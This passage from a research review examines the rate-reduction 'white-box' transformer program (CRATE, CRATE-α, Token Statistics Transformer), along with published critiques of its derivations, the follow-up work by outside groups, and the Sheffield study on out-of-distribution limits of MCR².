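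Smaller patches improved accuracy further. After pre-training on a larger image collection, CRATE-α reached 83.2 percent at Base size and 85.1 at Large. The team trained the Huge version on images with captions and tested it zero-shot, without training it on ImageNet's labels. It scored 72.3 percent, 2.5 points more than Large on the same test, but a standard ViT of the same size did better. On text, CRATE-α had a prediction loss of 3.14 after only 55 percent of its planned training, against 2.85 for a GPT-2 model of similar size (lower is better). GPT-2 dates from 2019, so CRATE-α was far behind the language models of its own time.

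CRATE-α scaled better partly because it was more like an ordinary transformer, whose corresponding block also has two separate matrices, a fourfold expansion in width and a skip connection. Yang and colleagues maintain that the network is still mathematically interpretable, but they justify the second dictionary mainly by its gain in accuracy and the skip connection by an intuitive explanation. Less of the layer therefore follows from the objective than in the original CRATE.

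They also present evidence of another kind of interpretability. The features of CRATE-α-Large can be used to separate objects from their backgrounds without training on object outlines, with an average precision of 1.4 out of 100, compared with 0.4 for a ViT. Both scores are very low, and a network could have this property even if its layers had not been derived mathematically.

### Does the attention step compress?

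The most direct challenge to the derivation came from the school that Ma directs at the University of Hong Kong. In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) examined whether CRATE's compression step lowers the coding rate as intended.

The approximate gradient has a first-order and a second-order term. Subtracting the first shrinks every token, and subtracting the second partly undoes this. The derivation by Yu and colleagues includes both, so the derived step scales the tokens down before adding the attention term. The layer they built leaves the tokens at full size, which amounts to dropping the first-order term, and the remaining step pushes the rate up.

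For example, a feature with the value 0.5 has a rate of ½ ln(1 + 0.5²), or 0.112 nats. The two parts of its gradient are 0.5 and −0.125. Subtracting both from the feature moves it to 0.125 and lowers the rate to 0.008 nats, while subtracting only the second moves it to 0.625 and raises the rate to 0.165 nats.

Hu and colleagues confirmed this with a stack of 12 attention steps and no sparsifying steps, using random subspaces and random data for 196 tokens. The attention step increased the rate at every layer.

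Some of that increase may come from longer tokens. For example, suppose two vectors of length one are 60 degrees apart, with a single subspace that covers the plane and ε² = 0.5. Adding the attention term once brings them to about 40 degrees apart and lengthens them, so their joint rate rises from 1.040 to 1.750 nats. When they are rescaled to length one, their rate is 0.945 nats, which is lower than at the start. If the tokens have a fixed length and the subspaces together fill the whole space, the first-order term is constant and dropping it does no harm. CRATE normalizes the tokens that enter each attention step, but the skip connection carries them forward without rescaling, so this defense of dropping the term only partly holds.

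The learned matrix W can reverse the sign of the attention term during training, so the objection applies most directly to the version with the derived matrix. Hu and colleagues trained that version and three others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version | Output of the attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
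| CRATE-C | Derived matrix | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-N | Derived matrix, sign reversed | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-T | Derived matrix, transposed | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| CRATE | Learned matrix W | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Reversing the sign, so that the step does lower the rate, helped a great deal. Transposing the matrix helped more, although the theory gives no reason to do it. So faithfulness to the objective can't be the main reason the best version works.

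Other findings in the study favor the group. In the full network before training, the objective improved over about the first nine of 12 layers and then worsened. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparsifying step also compresses the tokens, which would make up for the faulty attention step. As training went on, however, the objective got worse at almost every layer. They suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and that training restores information needed for classification.

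Yu and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, that training made the layers much better at compressing and sparsifying. The two results are hard to compare directly because the Berkeley group tracked the second and third terms separately on ImageNet, while the Hong Kong group combined all three terms on the smaller datasets.

Hu and colleagues also trained 64 networks with different settings to see whether sparse rate reduction predicts generalization, measured by the gap between training and validation loss. Among the narrower networks, the rank correlation was 0.445, which means that the measure put about 72 percent of pairs in the right order. This was the best of 23 measures, slightly ahead of one based on the classification margin, at 0.415. Adding sparse rate reduction to the training objective improved every version, though CRATE itself gained only 0.12 points on each dataset.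 The evidence is encouraging but covers only CRATE and closely related networks.

### The derivations that followed

The group does not seem to have published a direct reply. CRATE-α has the same attention step as CRATE, so the objection applies to it too.

The Token Statistics Transformer (2025), by Ziyang Wu, Pai, Yu, Ma and others, introduces a new attention step. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work. The new step uses only summary statistics of the tokens in each group, so the work only doubles. In the team's tests on images and text, the model performed competitively with standard transformers.

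Its derivation also avoids the error that Hu and colleagues found. It starts from an upper bound on the compression term and differentiates that bound without truncating a series, and the minus sign survives into the layer. With the groups held fixed, a small enough step must lower the bound. But the code still passes the result through a freely learned output matrix, so a trained layer is not guaranteed to compress.

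"Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization" (2025), also led by Wu, changes the training objective instead of deriving the network. DINO, the predecessor of the DINOv2 model mentioned earlier, learns from unlabeled images by producing matching features for different crops of the same picture. A network could do this by giving every picture the same features, and DINO's designers needed many carefully tuned techniques to prevent that. Identical features have a low coding rate, so Wu and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards a high coding rate. They could then remove most of those techniques, and the simplified versions of DINO and DINOv2 learned better features than the originals.

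Hu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to this method, because its layers aren't meant to carry out optimization steps. The network is an ordinary ViT, so it is not white-box in the group's sense. Only the training objective comes from the theory, as in the first MCR² experiments with ResNet-18.

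## How the terms travelled beyond the group

Since 2024, researchers outside the group have been able to learn its ideas from a conference, a free textbook and a university course, as well as from its papers. Some now build on the mathematics, while others use only the terms.

### The book and the course

Buchanan, Pai, Ma and Peng Wang of the University of Macau released the first version of their textbook, *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*, on August 18, 2025. Ma used it that autumn for a new postgraduate course at the University of Hong Kong, which the university's Institute of Data Science lists as DATA8014. The authors reorganized the book based on experience from the course and feedback from readers. They finished the second version in March 2026 and posted it as a preprint in June, under the title *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*.

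The second version has more on methods that other people invented. The first applied the rate reduction principle only to labeled images. Buchanan and colleagues added a case without labels and derived a version of CRATE for text, in which each token depends only on the tokens before it. They also now offer theoretical justifications for DINO, CLIP and other popular methods. These could introduce coding rate to readers who have no interest in CRATE. But the justifications came after the methods had succeeded, so they are weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would be.

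Much of the writing came from people with ties to the group. The chapter on unrolled networks grew out of Yu's thesis. Tong contributed to the chapters on autoencoding and applications, and Qing Qu, a professor who has co-written several of the group's papers, contributed to the denoising chapter. There are also signs of readers beyond these contributors. Besides Kerui Min's Chinese translation, there is an unofficial Romanian one by Jan Cavel, and two other readers sent in corrections.

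The authors call the book "open-source" and invite anyone to help update it. It is free to read, but its copyright page allows downloads for personal use only and forbids redistribution and derivative works, so it is not open-source in the usual sense. The group has also released code for its networks, which makes it easier for others to modify the networks or use them as a baseline.

### The Conference on Parsimony and Learning

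The Conference on Parsimony and Learning (CPAL) first met at the University of Hong Kong on January 3–6, 2024, according to HKU IDS's *CPAL2024 Summary* (2024). It moved to Stanford in March 2025 and to Tübingen, Germany, in March 2026. Buchanan helped organize the first meeting, but HKU IDS credited the conference to data scientists from universities around the world, so it was not just a project of Ma's group.

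In CPAL's *Conference Vision*, the organizers take a position very close to Ma's. They write that the world is highly structured and that a fundamental purpose of intelligence is to learn "parsimonious models" of it. The conference program is broader and includes optimization, signal processing and hardware. In 2026, speakers also discussed the safety and efficiency of large language models (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *CPAL Conference on Parsimony and Learning 2026 in Tübingen*, 2026).

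CPAL is small for a machine learning conference. A student who attended it at Stanford reported in HKU IDS's *Enriching One's Research Portfolio by Attending International Conferences* (2025) that it had a single stream of talks, so participants could attend all of them. Jason Lee, who co-advises Pai, was one of the speakers. The group has also published papers at CPAL, including one by Tong in 2024. CPAL probably does more to spread a general interest in low-dimensional structure than to spread coding rate in particular.

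### Training with rate reduction

Citations are the most common sign of outside interest, but they are weak evidence that the citing researchers agree. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the University of Sheffield, cites sixteen works that Ma co-wrote but concludes that MCR² can't guarantee reliable predictions when conditions change.

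*Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Tian, Ben Issaid and Bennis, April 2026) adapted the MCR² training objective to a network of devices that each hold part of the data. The three worked at the University of Oulu in Finland, and Tian has since moved to KTH in Stockholm. Most methods of this kind combine the weights of the devices' networks, which requires every device to use the same network design. But the coding rate in MCR² depends on the features only through ZZᵀ, a matrix that describes how far they spread in each direction. The devices can therefore exchange one such matrix per class, and each can run a different network.

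The exchange is necessary because devices that train separately can learn incompatible features. Suppose one device places cats along the first of two perpendicular directions and dogs along the second, while another does the reverse. With ε² = 0.5, each device reaches the best possible rate reduction, 0.294 nats. But when their features are pooled, both classes spread equally over both directions, and the rate reduction is zero. Tian and colleagues prevent this by requiring neighboring devices to have the same table for each class. They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

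### Changing the formula and the networks

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), at Southwest Jiaotong University in China, modified the group's coding rate formula in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function*. If the permitted error is as large as the total variance of the data, storing the data should take no bits, because the average can stand in for every sample. The group's formula still gives a positive rate. For two directions with a variance of 0.5 each and a permitted error of 1, it gives 0.693 nats. The team multiplied the identity matrix in the formula by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the rate zero at that point. They then derived a new version of ReduNet, which classified MNIST digits more accurately than the original.

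In January 2026, Liu, Hou and colleagues modified the group's Token Statistics Transformer in *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective*. The original network divides each token among subspaces according to how strongly it projects onto each one. The shares must add up to one, so a token that fits neither of two subspaces can still get a share of one half in each. Liu and colleagues calculate the shares with a separate learned matrix and switch off some of the subspaces for each image. These changes added almost no parameters and raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.42 to 66.87 percent for the smaller model and from 77.90 to 78.98 percent for the larger.

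The gain in accuracy is more convincing than the theory behind it. Liu and colleagues present a proof that their change increases the rate reduction. But their estimate of the compression term sums one contribution per direction, so switching directions off lowers the total even if the tokens are no more compact. Their code also keeps the original's freely learned output matrix, so the same doubt about trained layers applies.

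A network that appeared in August 2026 departs further from the group's designs. In *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, prepared for a 2027 conference, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2027) split CRATE's objective in two. They derived the layers from the compression and sparsity terms and left the first term, the coding rate of all the tokens, to the training objective. For that objective they used LeJEPA, Randall Balestriero and LeCun's method for learning from unlabeled images, which pushes features toward a Gaussian cloud equally wide in every direction.

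The substitution works because, for a given total variance, the coding rate is also highest when the variance is spread equally across directions. With ε² = 0.5, two directions with a variance of 1 each have a rate of 1.609 nats, but the rate falls to 1.522 if the variances are 1.5 and 0.5. Bai and colleagues proved that the two objectives have the same optimum when the total variance is fixed and only the variances matter. The match is looser in practice, because CRATE's term applies to the tokens and LeJEPA's to the embeddings of a batch of images.

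The resulting layers need no learned dictionary. They also scale the tokens down before adding the attention term, the part of the derivation that Hu and colleagues found missing from CRATE. All the networks in the table were trained the same way with LeJEPA. AoT is an attention-only transformer that Ma's group published in 2025.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (percent) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (percent) |
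|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 21.44 | 89.18 | 63.56 |
| Bai and colleagues' network | 14.36 | 88.88 | 63.54 |
| AoT | 14.35 | 84.20 | 57.48 |

The new network nearly matched CRATE with a third fewer parameters and clearly beat AoT at the same size. This is probably the best example so far of outsiders improving on the group's method while following its principles, although the comparison covers only small images.

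No one in Ma's group co-wrote any of these papers, so they show that the terms spread beyond it. But the last two are not independent of each other, because Liu's paper shares three of its four authors with Bai's, which came from the Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou.

### The other meanings of "white-box"

"White-box" had several established meanings before the group adopted it.

| Where people use the term | What makes a model white-box | Example |
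|---|---|---|
| Ma's group | Its designers derived the layers from a stated objective | CRATE |
| Interpretable machine learning | A person can follow how it reaches each answer | A small decision tree |
| Security | An attacker can see its weights | Any network with public weights |
| Engineering and medicine | Known laws supply its equations | A model of how a drug moves through the body |

A network can be white-box in one sense and not in another. A standard ViT with public weights is white-box to an attacker, even though its design came from trial and error. CRATE-Large has a derivation, but nobody could follow its millions of parameters the way they can follow a decision tree. Counting papers that contain "white-box" would therefore greatly overstate the group's influence, because many of them are about attacks or simple models and have nothing to do with coding rate.

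"Rate reduction" is much easier to trace. The phrase has unrelated uses in finance and medicine, but in machine learning it usually appears with the group's log-determinant formula. The Sheffield, Oulu, Chengdu and Zhengzhou researchers all include that formula and cite the group's papers for it.

In March 2026, Steffen Lukas of the Charité hospital in Berlin used both terms in a wider argument. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that large models are a poor choice for fields such as medicine and finance, where the rules keep changing, and recommends models whose structure prevents them from fitting unreliable detail. Lukas calls both CRATE and a four-parameter drug model "white-box", mixing two of the meanings in the table.

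Lukas asserts that a CRATE layer "cannot memorize noise", but the experiments don't include CRATE. They compare simple statistical models with standard neural networks and other common methods. In one test, the models were trained on older records to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested on records from later years. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A neural network's score fell from 0.954 on its training data to 0.760 on the latest records, while a simple regression's went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas prefers the regression because its score was more stable, but the neural network still scored slightly higher on the latest records. The study supports caution about training scores but provides no evidence about networks derived from rate reduction, such as CRATE.

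Other researchers are designing interpretable networks without using coding rate. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a language model called the ParityTransformer. Before each of its main processing blocks, the model has to express its internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large fixed list. A formula calculates the direction of most features from the binary digits of their position in the list. Each coordinate is positive or negative depending on whether a chosen set of those digits contains an even or odd number of ones. This makes all the directions nearly perpendicular, and the computer doesn't need to store them.

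Mack and colleagues judge interpretability by tests on the trained model, such as whether changing a feature changes the output as expected. On several of these tests, the ParityTransformer matched or beat a standard transformer with a separate tool for extracting features. However, training the 1.3-billion-parameter version takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much computation as training a standard transformer of similar ability. CRATE's derivation is meant to explain what each layer does, whereas the ParityTransformer is meant to make the information passing through the layers readable, and a network could achieve one of these aims without the other.

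### The Sheffield study

Lukas also claims that optimizing rate reduction recovers "the invariant causal structure" in data, meaning the relationships that hold everywhere. The Sheffield study of September 2026 gives a simple counterexample.

Suppose a program has to tell two kinds of bird apart using two yes-or-no features, the bird's shape and the background. The shape always matches the kind of bird. The background also matches in every training image, but only because of where people took the photographs. One encoder uses only the shape and another uses only the background, and each places the two classes along perpendicular directions. Both reach the highest possible rate reduction, which is again 0.294 nats when d = 2 and ε² = 0.5. If we then swap the backgrounds, the second encoder still separates the classes perfectly and its rate reduction is still 0.294 nats, but a classifier trained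 on its features gets every image wrong.

This happens because MCR² measures how well the classes are separated, not which class lies in which direction. The same is true if the background indicates the correct class in only 99 percent of training images. The background encoder's rate reduction is 0.278 nats before and after the swap, while its error rate rises from 1 percent to 99 percent.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this argument. Once the training data contains exceptions, the shape encoder scores higher than the background encoder, so finding the exact optimum would avoid the mistake. Their theorem shows only that a score very close to the best doesn't guarantee avoiding it, not that training leads to the bad solution. The problem isn't unique to MCR² either. If two features both predict every training label perfectly, cross-entropy doesn't favor the reliable one.

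Zhou and colleagues also considered the common remedy of training in several environments and looking for a solution that is optimal in all of them. In their version, one linear transformation of the features had to give the highest rate reduction in every environment. The background encoder meets this requirement because its two directions are perpendicular wherever the photographs come from. They conclude that a remedy would need extra information about which relationships are stable, such as pairs of images that differ only in ways that don't affect the label.

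To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Zhou and colleagues used Waterbirds, a collection of bird images made to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch with MCR², then froze it and fitted a simple classifier to its features. They report results for the test images in which bird and background don't match.

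| Test images | Number | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over water | 2,255 | 57.07 |
| Waterbirds over land | 642 | 10.90 |
| Both groups | 2,897 | 46.84 |

The network clearly failed on waterbirds over land, and its overall accuracy was slightly worse than guessing. But the experiment can't show that MCR² caused the failure, because Zhou and colleagues did not train the same network with cross-entropy. Networks trained the ordinary way also tend to pick up background cues, so one might have done just as badly, or worse. The published setup uses a single random seed. There are also no accuracy figures for birds on their usual backgrounds, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the backgrounds and how much from a weak network.

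The results also don't fit a classifier that uses only the background, which would have gotten almost all of these images wrong. The network got more than half of the landbirds right, perhaps because it had learned something about the birds or because it was biased toward the label "landbird". Maps of which pixels most affected the features highlighted the backgrounds, but the paper shows them for only one training image per class.

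The theoretical result is therefore the stronger part of the study. It shows that a high rate reduction does not prove that a network has learned the right features. It does not show whether MCR² is more or less vulnerable to misleading backgrounds than ordinary training. A cross-entropy run on the same images would help to settle that question. The group does not appear to have replied.
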